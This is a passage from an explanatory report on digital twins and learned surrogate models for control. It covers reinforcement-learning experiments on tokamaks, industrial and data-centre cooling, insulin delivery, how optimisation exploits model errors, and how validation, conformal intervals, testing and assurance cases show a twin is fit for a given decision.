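Adishchev and colleagues at the company Next Step Fusion studied a longer task, but only in simulation. Their policy had to raise the current of a small plasma in a model of EAST, a Chinese tokamak, and detach the plasma from the wall. It then had to hold the new shape until 1.2 seconds had passed. They tested the policy on 1,024 combinations of targets. The policy formed the required shape in 86% of them, held it for more than half a second in 67% and still had it at the end in 58%.

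The policy did much better at lower target currents, holding the shape to the end in about 73% of cases at 200–300 kA but only 28% at 300–350 kA. The company believes many of the failed targets are impossible without external heating. That may be right, but a failed run alone doesn't show whether the target was impossible or the controller was poor. Mass testing is still one of the main advantages of a simulator, because engineers can learn where not to use a policy before they try it on the machine.

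### Steering away from an instability

The next experiment, reported in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), gave the policy less direct control. It was run on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. A tearing instability breaks the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma and often leads to a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the machine. High pressure is desirable for fusion but tends to make tearing more likely.

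Physics simulations of tearing were too slow for live control, so the researchers trained the policy on a learned model. From the plasma's measured profiles and the planned actions, this model predicted the pressure P and a tearing risk T 25 milliseconds ahead. The reward was

R = P if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

Here P is pressure on a normalised scale and k is the highest risk that earns a positive reward. With k = 0.5, a pressure of 2.3 earns 2.3 points at a risk of 0.4, but −0.1 points at a risk of 0.6. The reward therefore strongly favoured keeping the risk just below k.

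The policy set two targets, the total power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. DIII-D's existing control system converted them into coil currents and commands for eight separate beams, and it also enforced limits that the researchers had set. In this report's terms, the policy had supervisory control. Five discharges show the main results:

| Control | Setting | Outcome |
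|---|---|---|
| Conventional feedback | Pressure target 1.7 | Stable |
| Conventional feedback | Pressure target 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| Policy | k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s |
| Policy | k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end of the main phase |
| Policy | k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end, with a risk near 0.7 after 3.5 s |

The most cautious policy failed because its training had left out the minimum beam power, which the researchers had set to stop the plasma from falling into a state that confines energy less well. As the risk rose, the policy commanded a further reduction in power, but the power was already at the minimum. The learned model could have forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, which was enough warning, but the policy had no effective action left. A policy needs to be trained with the same limits that apply in the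 plant.

Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. The table has one discharge for each setting, and plasma conditions vary between discharges. The estimates of tearing risk also appear to come from the model used to train the policy, so they are not an independent check. Plasma survival is better evidence, and on that measure the policy with k = 0.5 did better than conventional feedback with the higher pressure target. The policy also achieved more pressure over time than the stable conventional discharge.

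### Planning a safe shutdown

Reinforcement learning can also produce a plan that people check before it is carried out. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used it to plan the ramp-down, when operators reduce the plasma's current and energy at the end of a discharge. Reducing the current too quickly can itself cause a disruption.

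Their twin combined physical equations, which tracked energy and particles, with neural networks, which supplied terms that physicists can't easily calculate. One network could adjust by at most 25% the standard formulas' estimates of how long the plasma retains energy and particles. The researchers trained the twin on 311 discharges. Only five of these were near the high-performance conditions of interest, and none of the five had a complete ramp-down. The twin could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second on one GPU.

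That speed let the researchers test each plan against many possible plasmas, varying the starting state, the heating, the energy losses and the errors of the shape controller. The reward penalised time, current and stored energy, with a further penalty when the probability of crossing a stability limit exceeded 5%. This produced a schedule of actions that depended only on time. Researchers programmed it into TCV's control system by hand before the discharge, and the existing controllers tried to follow it.

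Because the schedule could not respond to the plasma, it had to work despite any errors. One early schedule failed when the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan. The growth rate of vertical movements rose about tenfold, and the plasma moved out of position and disrupted. The researchers then added errors in this gap to the simulated conditions. A later discharge had similar errors without the same loss of stability.

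Under the original schedule, the plasma had disrupted at about 80 kA, with about 4 kJ of stored energy. The goal was to get down to 40 kA and 0.5 kJ. After retraining the model on new data between experiments, which took less than ten hours, the researchers ended four discharges below 40 kA on the last day. Two of these started from 170 kA instead of the usual 140 kA, and the database contained no ramp-down from those conditions. Such an increase can be risky. At JET, a larger tokamak in Britain, raising the current by about 15% had increased the share of discharges that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

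The experiment involved only nine discharges, and the researchers used two of them to fix an old software fault. The improvement in stored energy was statistically significant whether or not those two were included, but the improvement in current was significant only when they were excluded. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and the machine's condition changes over time. They also note that the schedules were simple, so an expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones. The twin may therefore have contributed more than the learning algorithm.

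Of these three fusion experiments, this one comes closest to the National Academies' definition of a twin, because data from the machine repeatedly updated the model and the model informed later decisions. Under Kritzinger's scheme it would count only as a digital model, because people transferred the plans to the machine. The experiment also gave people the clearest chance to intervene, since they could reject or change a schedule before the discharge began.

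### Cooling buildings and data centres

Cooling systems change more slowly than plasmas and tolerate more error, and companies have run learned controllers on them for much longer. In 2018, Google and DeepMind described a system that chose new cooling settings for Google's data centres every five minutes. A local control system checked each command, and operators could switch out of AI control at any time. The companies reported average energy savings of about 30%.

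In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues (2022) then tested a similar approach at two commercial sites with the equipment maker Trane. They reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% compared with the existing control. Their system learned from the sites' operating data to predict the long-term result of each action, without a detailed simulator of the building. These results show that learned predictions can be useful for control, but provide little evidence about the value of a full twin.

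Meta made more use of simulation. In 2024, it described a policy for controlling the supply of cooling air, trained on a physics-based model of its data centres. Meta reported that in a pilot, the supply fans used 20% less energy and water use fell by 4%. The fan figure covers only part of the cooling system, so it isn't comparable with Google's 30% or with the savings at the Trane sites. All these figures come from companies that developed or used the systems.

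### A chemical plant

The case closest to the invented reactor is a distillation column in Japan. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR announced in 2022 that a reinforcement-learning policy had controlled the column for 35 consecutive days. Operators had adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automatic control did not work for this process. The policy had to keep the product within its specification and liquid levels in range while making good use of waste heat. Yokogawa trained the policy on a plant simulator before using it on the column.

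ENEOS Materials, which took over the business from JSR, formally adopted the system in 2023 after about a year of further use. The companies reported that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. The column can't run under both kinds of control at once, so changes in weather, raw material or production rate may explain part of the difference. The longer period is better evidence of reliability than the original 35 days, which covered only part of one winter.

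### Adjusting automated insulin delivery

*Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery* (Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest study design among these cases. It reports a six-month randomised trial that 72 people with type 1 diabetes completed. Participants used an automated system that combines a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and an insulin pump. The researchers fitted a twin, a mathematical model of glucose and insulin, to each person's data and used it every two weeks to optimise the settings of that person's control algorithm. Participants could also replay past days on their twin to see what would have happened with, for example, a different insulin dose.

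Both groups received this help and ordinary feedback, which consisted of standard graphs and statistics, but in a different order. With the twin, participants' time in the target glucose range rose from 72% to 77%, about 1.2 hours more a day. Their average glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term blood glucose, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. The ordinary feedback added no benefit over automated delivery alone.

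The twin changed only the settings of the existing algorithm, which continued to decide how much insulin to deliver from minute to minute. A slow or interrupted calculation by the twin would therefore not have stopped delivery. The trial tested the new settings and the replays together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the twin's optimisation and how much from what people learned by experimenting with the twin.

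## Why can an accurate model still lead to unsafe control?

Engineers usually judge a surrogate by its average error on recorded data, but a controller uses it to compare many possible actions. The controller carries out the action with the best forecast, which changes the states the system visits next. A surrogate with a low average error can still lead to an unsafe action. The cause may be the search for a plan, gaps in the training data, or a faulty input that the whole twin shares.

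### Optimisation selects favourable errors

Suppose the invented reactor's controller compares 100 plans that would all produce a true peak of 92.5 °C, half a degree above the operating limit. The surrogate's peak forecasts are correct on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1 °C. The lowest of the 100 forecasts will be about 2.5 °C too low on average, so the controller picks a plan that seems to peak at a safe temperature of about 90 °C.

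Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, a decision-maker chooses among three options of equal true value, using unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the chosen option is on average 0.85 too high. The effect weakens when the true values differ, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best option, but it weakens much more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction puts the average overestimate at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart, up from 0.22 and 0.05 in the original paper.

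The average gap grows slowly with the number of plans, from 1.5 °C with ten to 3.2 °C with 1,000. Errors that all the plans share don't contribute to the average gap, because they can't make one plan look better than another. If three-quarters of the error variance were common to all 100 plans, it would halve to about 1.25 °C.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If engineers knew that true peaks averaged 92.5 °C and varied between plans with a standard deviation of 1 °C, they would move a forecast of 90 °C halfway towards that average, to 91.25 °C. The adjustment requires a good estimate of the surrogate's errors. Engineers can also check the chosen plan with a separate model whose errors did not influence the choice.

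Learned surrogates add a further difficulty because many of their errors are built into the model, where a search over actions can find them repeatedly. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this model exploitation. *CriticJEPA* (2026) notes that optimising actions against a learned model can favour unfamiliar inputs for which the predictions are too optimistic. In an example from *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a simulated robot arm reached for a cube and missed, but the learned model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway.

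A better search could not fix that error, so the researchers ran the planner, added its failures to the model's training data and retrained both. On the harder version of the task, success rose from 66.6% to 84.8% with one model and from 83.4% to 88.6% with another. A chemical plant can't collect failures as freely, so its engineers would have to simulate most of them in a high-fidelity model.

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *WingBench*, measured how far this kind of checking helps in aircraft design. Their surrogate scored a wing in about a second, while a detailed flow simulation took about 30 processor-core hours. It had learned only from simulations that worked, and it often gave high scores to wings that the simulator could not handle. The table shows how often the simulator returned a valid result for the wings that three related search methods selected:

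| Use of the simulation results | Low lift | Medium lift | High lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 37% |
| To reorder a fixed list of candidates | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| To guide the search for new candidates | 4% | 77% | 77% |

Feedback helped only when it changed which wings the search proposed. A failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing is bad, and designers have far more time than a controller does. But the same approach could help engineers test control policies offline if they use each failure to search for better policies instead of reordering the ones they have.

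### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real system. The paper proves that when the set of possible policies is rich enough, every imperfect model is exploitable, however low its prediction error, except in trivial cases or when the model happens to rank all policies correctly.

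Large reversals are avoidable if the controller doesn't plan too far ahead. The paper derives a "safe horizon", measured in steps:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

δ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones. The reward at each step also lies between 0 and 1, and ε is the largest tolerable reversal in total reward. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe planning horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ by a factor of 100, to 0.0001, extends the horizon only about ninefold, to 101 steps.

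The theory covers systems with a finite number of states, and it is too strict for the reactor. Suppose engineers rounded all temperatures to the nearest 0.1 °C. From 84 °C with no extra coolant, the surrogate would forecast 84.1 °C and the reactor would reach 84.2 °C. Under the formula, this counts as complete disagreement (δ = 1), which limits plans to two steps at ε = 1. The theory explains why long plans are risky, but engineers would need a measure of error in degrees to choose the reactor's horizon.

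### Control moves the system away from its training data

Suppose past operators kept the reactor within 1 °C of 80 °C. In their records, the surrogate's one-minute error never exceeds 0.03 °C. If a new controller holds the reactor at 90 °C to speed up production, the error rises to 0.30 °C, although neither the surrogate nor the reactor has changed.

*Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2021) describes similar gaps in building data. Occupants heat rooms when it is cold and cool them when it is hot, so even several years of records contain almost no heating in summer. The researchers trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent neural network, on such records. It fitted the training data better than their physics-based model, but it predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating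 on. A controller that relied on it might therefore cool a room to warm it.

They addressed this by building the known physics into the network. A simple linear part guarantees that heating raises the predicted temperature and cooling lowers it, while a neural network learns the rest. The combined model was up to 40% more accurate than the physics-based model on three-day forecasts and about as accurate as the LSTM on validation data. The guarantee covers the direction of each effect but not its size. The reactor's surrogate already gets the directions right but still underestimates self-heating.

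Another approach is to keep the controller away from unfamiliar states. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites MOReL, which ends the simulated run at any highly uncertain step, so the policy learns to avoid such steps. This depends on recognising which steps are uncertain, and that recognition can fail when the surrogate does. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which wings the simulator would reject. The classifiers' AUC, a score where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, was 0.65–0.71 on data like their training data, but ranged from 0.41 to 0.75 on the wings that the optimisers proposed.

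Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome in a way that makes the prediction look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

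Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model is used for two equally large groups of patients, one with slow-growing tumours and one with fast-growing tumours. When everyone is treated, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive for six months. If the second group is no longer treated, its survival falls to 20%, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because more patients die as predicted. Routine monitoring of accuracy would record an improvement. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate the effect of the treatment itself. A randomised trial, like the one that tested twins for insulin delivery, measures whether patients do better.

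### Data gathered under control may not identify the model

Suppose the reactor's controller always adds half a point of coolant for each degree above 80 °C, so u = 0.5x. The true equation, x(next) = 1.05x − 0.5u, then becomes x(next) = 0.80x. A rival model with coefficients 1.02 and 0.44 also gives 0.80x, as does any other pair whose first number minus half the second equals 0.80. More data of the same kind would not show which pair is right, but the choice matters as soon as the controller changes:

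| Coolant rule | Real reactor | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0.5x | 0.80x | 0.80x |
| u = 0.06x | 1.02x | 0.994x |
| u = 0 | 1.05x | 1.02x |

An engineer who wanted to save coolant might use the rival model, which had zero error on the old records, to choose u = 0.06x. The model forecasts that a reactor at 84 °C would slowly return to 80 °C, but the real reactor would heat up and pass its 92 °C limit in the 56th minute.

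The problem also arises in real equipment. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) analyzes a simple system under feedback control with three unknown parameters and shows that engineers cannot use the data to tell two of them apart. They could identify all three if they ran the same system without feedback.

The standard remedy is to add a small test signal r that does not depend on the temperature, so that u = 0.5x + r. The real reactor then follows x(next) = 0.80x − 0.5r, while the rival model predicts 0.80x − 0.44r. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses such a signal with neural networks, and requires the controlled system to be stable so that the measurements stay bounded. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) reaches a similar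 conclusion for models of power grid demand. The input has to be "persistently exciting", meaning that it varies enough to reveal every parameter.

Such a test takes time and disturbs the plant. With r at plus or minus 1 point, the two reactor models differ by only 0.06 °C a minute. If each measured change has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, about 100 minutes of testing would separate them by three standard errors. Doubling r would cut this to 25 minutes, but it would also raise or lower the temperature by 1 °C in a minute, which may be harmless at 80 °C but unacceptable at 91 °C.

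Changing the controller's rule can also determine the coefficients. A period with u = 0.3x would give x(next) = 0.90x, and only the coefficients 1.05 and 0.5 fit both this and the earlier 0.80x.

### One bad input can mislead every component

A twin's estimator, surrogate and controller often depend on the same sensors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) warns that a small early error can spread through later modules and affect the twin's control suggestions.

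Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads 3 °C too low and the one-minute controller is set to hold 90 °C. The real temperature settles at 93.46 °C, above the operating limit, while the thermometer reads 90.46 °C. The gap between forecast and reading is 0.46 °C, compared with 0.31 °C for a correct thermometer, so an alarm based on this gap would probably not go off.

A frozen reading can be even harder to notice. Suppose the reactor is steady at 83.09 °C when the data link fails and keeps repeating the last value. If a disturbance then raises the real temperature by 1 °C, the reported gap stays at 0.09 °C and the controller continues to add 0.31 points of coolant, even as the reactor passes 92 °C in the 45th minute.

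Late data can destabilise a controller that works well with current data. With current readings, the one-minute controller removes 97% of any deviation from its steady temperature each minute. If every reading arrives a minute late and the controller treats it as current, the deviation d follows

d(next) = 1.05d − 1.02d(previous)

The temperature then swings above and below its steady value, and the swings grow by about 1% a minute until the coolant flow reaches zero. If the readings carry time stamps, the twin can use its surrogate and the last coolant command to estimate the present temperature, and the reactor settles at 83.19 °C, only 0.10 °C hotter than with current readings. Time stamps also let the controller reject data that are too old.

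The crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 showed how dangerous a shared input can be, although the software had no learned model. A control function on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor's reading was wrong, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. All 189 people on board died. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree too much.

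Redundant sensors help most when they don't fail for the same reason. Two thermometers in the same fouled pocket of the reactor wall might show the same wrong temperature.

### Why average error can rank models wrongly

A model's average error mostly reflects its accuracy in the states that are common in the test data, but a controller may depend on its accuracy in a few rare ones. Suppose the reactor is at 81 °C in 99% of the test records and at 91 °C in the rest. The existing surrogate's average error is 0.033 °C. A second model is exact below 90 °C but forecasts 2 °C too low above that, yet its average error is lower, at 0.020 °C.

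The second model is much more dangerous, even though it looks better. If a controller adds just enough coolant to keep the forecast at or below 92 °C, the real temperature can reach 92.37 °C with the existing surrogate and 94 °C with the second model. Squaring the errors before averaging them would reveal the second model's weakness in this case. But if the records contained no data from 91 °C, the second model would appear perfect on either measure.

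Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether more accurate models lead to better control. In simulation, they trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for making a two-legged robot run. They compared each model's likelihood, which measures the probability it assigned to the true outcomes, with the reward a controller earned by using it. Controllers tended to earn more with higher-likelihood models when the test data came from expert runs, but there was no clear relationship when the data came from the whole range of states.

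The researchers then deliberately changed the last layer of one pole-balancing model, about 1% of its parameters, to make control worse without reducing the model's likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly, so a likelihood test could not have detected the worse control. Because this was an artificial attack, it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model.

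Lambert and colleagues improved control with small data sets by giving more weight to data near the best known trajectory. But performance fell when the data came only from very close to that trajectory, because the model could not handle small departures from it. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, which engineers rarely do. The National Academies suggest a related approach, in which engineers build surrogates that are accurate for the decision's objective and limits without reproducing the whole system.

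Accuracy still matters, particularly if it holds for every plan the controller might consider. If each plan's forecast peak is within 1 °C of the truth, the chosen plan can be at most 2 °C hotter than the coolest one available. An average error of 1 °C does not guarantee this. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) assumes a similar bound over all control inputs and finds that more accurate surrogates supply better initial plans. It still keeps a second optimisation on the original model, because no guarantee covers complex systems.

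### How much can feedback and caution absorb?

Many control engineers would reply that controllers have always used imperfect models. The invented reactor supports their point, because its one-minute controller settles within 0.1 °C of its target despite the surrogate's error. *Dream-MPC* (2026) offers some experimental support from a simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum. Across three training runs with ten test episodes each, the rewards its learned model predicted were close to those the controller earned. The paper suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step probably prevented the controller from exploiting the model's errors. The result covers only one task, and models of other systems may be less accurate.

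Feedback can compensate for an error only if the measurement reveals it in time and the controller still has an effective action. The frozen reading fails the first condition, and the fouled reactor fails the second because its controller runs out of cooling above 88 °C. A reactor that responds slowly, has accurate sensors and has plenty of spare cooling can therefore tolerate a much less accurate surrogate than one that runs close to its limits.

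Conservative planning is safe only if the safety margin covers the forecast error for the plan the controller chooses. Suppose forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A margin of 2 °C would be enough for about 98% of plans picked at random. But if the controller picks the plan with the lowest forecast from 100 that would actually get equally hot, the same margin would be enough only about 10% of the time. Getting back to 98% would take a margin of about 3.5 °C.

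### Failures outside simulation

Real failures involving learned models occurred in two of the fusion experiments. At TCV, the plasma disrupted during a planned ramp-down, and at DIII-D, it became unstable under the most cautious policy. Both failures happened in research machines during tests of new methods.

The other cases are less like an industrial accident. The robot arm, the wings and the pole on a cart were all simulated, the cancer patients were hypothetical, and the Lion Air software was conventional. None of these cases is an accident at a working plant that investigators traced to a learned twin, so the rate of such accidents is unknown. The lack of such cases may reflect how few published twins act on their equipment more than how safe those twins are.

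To trace an accident to a twin, investigators would also need records of the model version in use, its time-stamped inputs, its forecasts and the plans it rejected. Even these might not be enough. In the example of the faulty thermometer, the forecasts and readings in the twin's log would be within half a degree of each other, and investigators would need data from another sensor to discover that the reactor had been at 93.46 °C.

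## What evidence shows that a twin is good enough for a given decision?

The invented reactor's surrogate is accurate enough to hold the reactor close to 83 °C if the controller replans every minute. Using it to choose setpoints would be dangerous, because it would rate 89 °C as safe even though that setpoint is unsafe if the extra coolant fails for ten minutes. Engineers therefore have to show that a twin is accurate enough for particular decisions under particular conditions, rather than accurate in general. Those decisions and conditions make up the twin's validated range.

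### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

Verification checks that software solves its equations correctly. Validation tests the model's predictions against the physical system for a particular use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong a prediction may be and what could cause the error.

The surrogate's equation predicts that the reactor, starting at 84 °C with 4 extra points of coolant, will be at 82.08 °C after one minute. A program that returned 82.80 °C would fail verification. The real reactor reaches 82.20 °C, so validation would show an error of 0.12 °C even in a program that passed verification. Uncertainty quantification would replace the single forecast with a range reflecting the thermometer's noise and the engineers' doubts about the self-heating rate.

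The National Academies conclude that this work must continue throughout a twin's life, because the physical system, the model, the data and the decision can all change. In the reactor, the cooling surfaces may foul, software may refit the surrogate, a technician may replace the thermometer, or an operator may ask a new question. The Academies find that methods for judging accuracy are mature for some equation-based models of a single kind of physics, but less so for models fitted to data and for systems that combine several kinds of physics. They also want twins to notify users of each update and show how it changes the evidence for the twin's accuracy.

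Validation becomes harder once the twin is in use. Before release, engineers can choose tests that cover the whole range of conditions. Afterwards, as Chen and colleagues point out, they have only the data from normal operation, so a reactor held at 83 °C provides no evidence about the twin's accuracy at 91 °C. Successive errors also tend to be similar, which reduces the information in each new reading. If errors one minute apart have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls geometrically as the gap grows, a day's 1,440 readings provide only as much information about the average error as 76 independent ones. Drift detectors can warn that conditions have changed, but they don't show whether the twin is still good enough for its task.

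### Matching the evidence to the risk

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much evidence a model needs. ASME wrote it for medical devices, and the US Food and Drug Administration draws on it when reviewing simulation evidence, but its reasoning applies to other models too.

Engineers first state the question they need to answer and the model's context of use, meaning its exact role in answering that question. They then judge the risk of relying on the model. This risk depends on the model's influence, which is how much weight its output carries relative to other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the evidence for the model has to be.

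The reactor's surrogate would need different evidence for each of these uses:

| Use | Influence | Consequence of an error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate next month's coolant use | Moderate, because managers also have past bills | Low, because only the budget would be wrong | Comparison with past months |
| Hold 83 °C, replanning every minute | High | Low, because the thermometer reveals errors well below the limit | One-minute errors at temperatures and coolant flows around the target |
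| Choose a setpoint that survives ten minutes without extra coolant | High | High, because the reactor could pass 92 °C before cooling returns | Ten-minute forecasts checked against independent evidence up to 92 °C |

V&V 40 divides the evidence into 13 factors, including software quality, numerical error and the choice of test conditions. Two of them concern applicability, which is whether the quantities and conditions in the tests match those involved in the decision. The reactor's records contain almost no data from above 90 °C, so they would score poorly on applicability for the third use, however well the surrogate fitted them. If the evidence falls short, engineers can collect more, improve the model or give it a smaller role.

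The method depends heavily on judgement. It sets no universal pass marks, and two teams could disagree about how much influence a model has. Influence can also change while the software stays the same. If operators check every recommendation at first but later accept them automatically, the twin's influence has grown, and the original evidence may no longer be enough.

### Turning past errors into an interval

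Split conformal prediction is a simple way to attach an interval to a forecast. Engineers train the surrogate on one set of data and measure its errors on a separate set, the calibration data. With 99 calibration cases, for example, they sort the absolute errors and take the 90th smallest. The interval for a new forecast is the forecast plus or minus that error.

This gives a 90% interval because of a counting argument. If the new case resembles the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 errors. The chance that it is among the smallest 90 is therefore 90%. In general, for n calibration errors and an allowed miss rate a, engineers take the error with rank

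k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up

The precise condition is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, so any of them could equally well have been the new one. Chen and colleagues note that the method then needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It doesn't need a good surrogate either, although a poor one will produce wide intervals. High confidence requires a lot of data. With 99 errors, the formula for a 99.9% interval gives a rank of 100, but there are only 99 errors to rank. Engineers would need at least 999 calibration cases.

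The 90% is an average over all cases, and the misses can be concentrated where they matter most. Suppose the reactor's 99 calibration temperatures are spread evenly between 80 and 84 °C, and measurement noise is negligible. The surrogate's error is 0.03x, so the 90th smallest error is 0.108 °C. An interval of ±0.108 °C contains the true temperature whenever the reactor starts the minute below 83.6 °C, but always misses it when the reactor starts above that, which happens in the hottest tenth of cases.

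Engineers can reduce this problem by scaling the errors. If they divided each error by x before sorting, they would get 0.03 every time, and the interval of ±0.03x would be correct at every temperature. But they would have to guess in advance that errors grow in proportion to x.

### How control breaks the guarantee

A controller can easily create cases unlike those used for calibration. If it moved the reactor from the calibrated range to 90 °C, the surrogate's error would be 0.30 °C, and the ±0.108 °C interval would miss every time. The controller also chooses the plan with the most favourable forecast, so the chosen plan isn't a typical case even if the temperature stays in the calibrated range.

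Adaptive versions adjust the interval as results arrive. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a widely used one in 2021. It replaces the fixed miss rate a with one that changes after each forecast:

a(next) = a + γ(0.10 − m)

Here m is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers a by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises a by 0.001. These changes cancel out when there are nine hits for every miss.

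Gibbs and Candès proved that the share of misses approaches 10% for any sequence of data. If a starts at 0.10, the share after T forecasts differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.01 and one forecast a minute, this limit is 6.3 percentage points after a day and 0.9 after a week.

This guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but it doesn't apply to any particular minute. Suppose the reactor jumped to 89 °C and lost its extra coolant, while the adaptive method kept using the original 99 errors. The interval would miss 11 times in a row before the method widened it to infinity. In those 11 minutes, the reactor would pass its operating limit and reach the 95 °C trip. The infinite interval would then count as a hit but be useless to a controller. Adaptive intervals are therefore better suited to monitoring a twin over weeks than to proving that its next command is safe.

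### How much can testing prove?

A long record without failures is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

Engineers need about 3,000 trials with no failures to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, a guideline statisticians call the rule of three. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 trials in total. A system that really fails once in 1,000 trials has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and that result would rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

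The trials also have to resemble real use. A day of minute-by-minute reactor readings does not count as 1,440 independent trials, because conditions in each minute depend on those in the minute before. If engineers instead treated each planned loss of coolant as one trial and ran two a day, 3,000 trials would take more than four years. Strictly, any update to the twin during that time would restart the count.

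Engineers can run thousands of trials in simulation, but the results apply to the simulator and may not hold for the real system. The 89 °C setpoint would pass 3,000 ten-minute coolant failures simulated with the surrogate, but the real reactor would exceed 92 °C in every such failure. Simulated tests are still useful for finding failures because engineers can choose difficult cases. They are evidence of a low failure rate only if separate evidence shows that the simulator is accurate in those same cases.

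### An assurance case for a twin of UK airspace

Because no single test is enough, engineers in safety-critical industries often combine their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a stated claim about a system holds for a stated use. One detailed example comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the UK's main provider of air traffic services), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The partners built a twin of UK airspace to train and test AI agents that control air traffic. Here "agent" means any program that issues instructions to aircraft, with or without a language model.

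*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin works. It covers the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, from about 19,500 feet upwards, and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A user chooses one or more sectors to simulate (a sector is a block of airspace that controllers manage). Aircraft elsewhere follow recorded or live tracks. When an aircraft enters a simulated sector, the twin starts predicting its motion, and an agent can tell it to turn, climb, descend or change speed. A simulated pilot carries out each instruction after a realistic delay. The agent receives a wind forecast but not the "true" wind.

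Controllers usually don't know an aircraft's weight or exactly how its pilot will fly, so the same instruction can lead to different paths. The industry's standard model, known as BADA, predicts a single path for each type of aircraft. The Bluebird twin keeps BADA's energy equations but replaces some of its fixed values with profiles learned from past flights. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, give the drag of a descending aircraft at altitude h as

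D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ is the average profile and the φ terms are typical ways flights differ from it. For each aircraft, the twin draws the weights α at random from a distribution fitted to the records. Two simulated Boeing 737s can therefore descend differently, as real ones do, while the energy equations help keep both paths physically plausible. For a single best forecast, the twin uses only the average profile.

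Keane and colleagues begin their assurance case with the goal claim that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". They define the terms in this claim and divide the argument into four parts. Each part contains narrower claims, the evidence needed for them, and the assumptions and reasons behind the choice of evidence.

| Part of the argument | Standard of comparison | Example of a check |
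|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The real world | Radar positions arrive about every six seconds, without large gaps |
| Virtual environment | Data from the pipeline | Replayed aircraft appear in the right place and follow the recorded instructions |
| Trajectory predictor | The replay | The best single forecast has a smaller error than BADA |
| AI agents | Human controllers | Agents always keep aircraft separated, and match experienced controllers on other measures |

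This structure helps engineers find the source of an error. If a simulated aircraft turns at the wrong moment, they can check whether the records were wrong, the twin misread the instruction or the predictor failed. Each part depends on the ones above it, so a fault in the data pipeline would weaken the whole argument.

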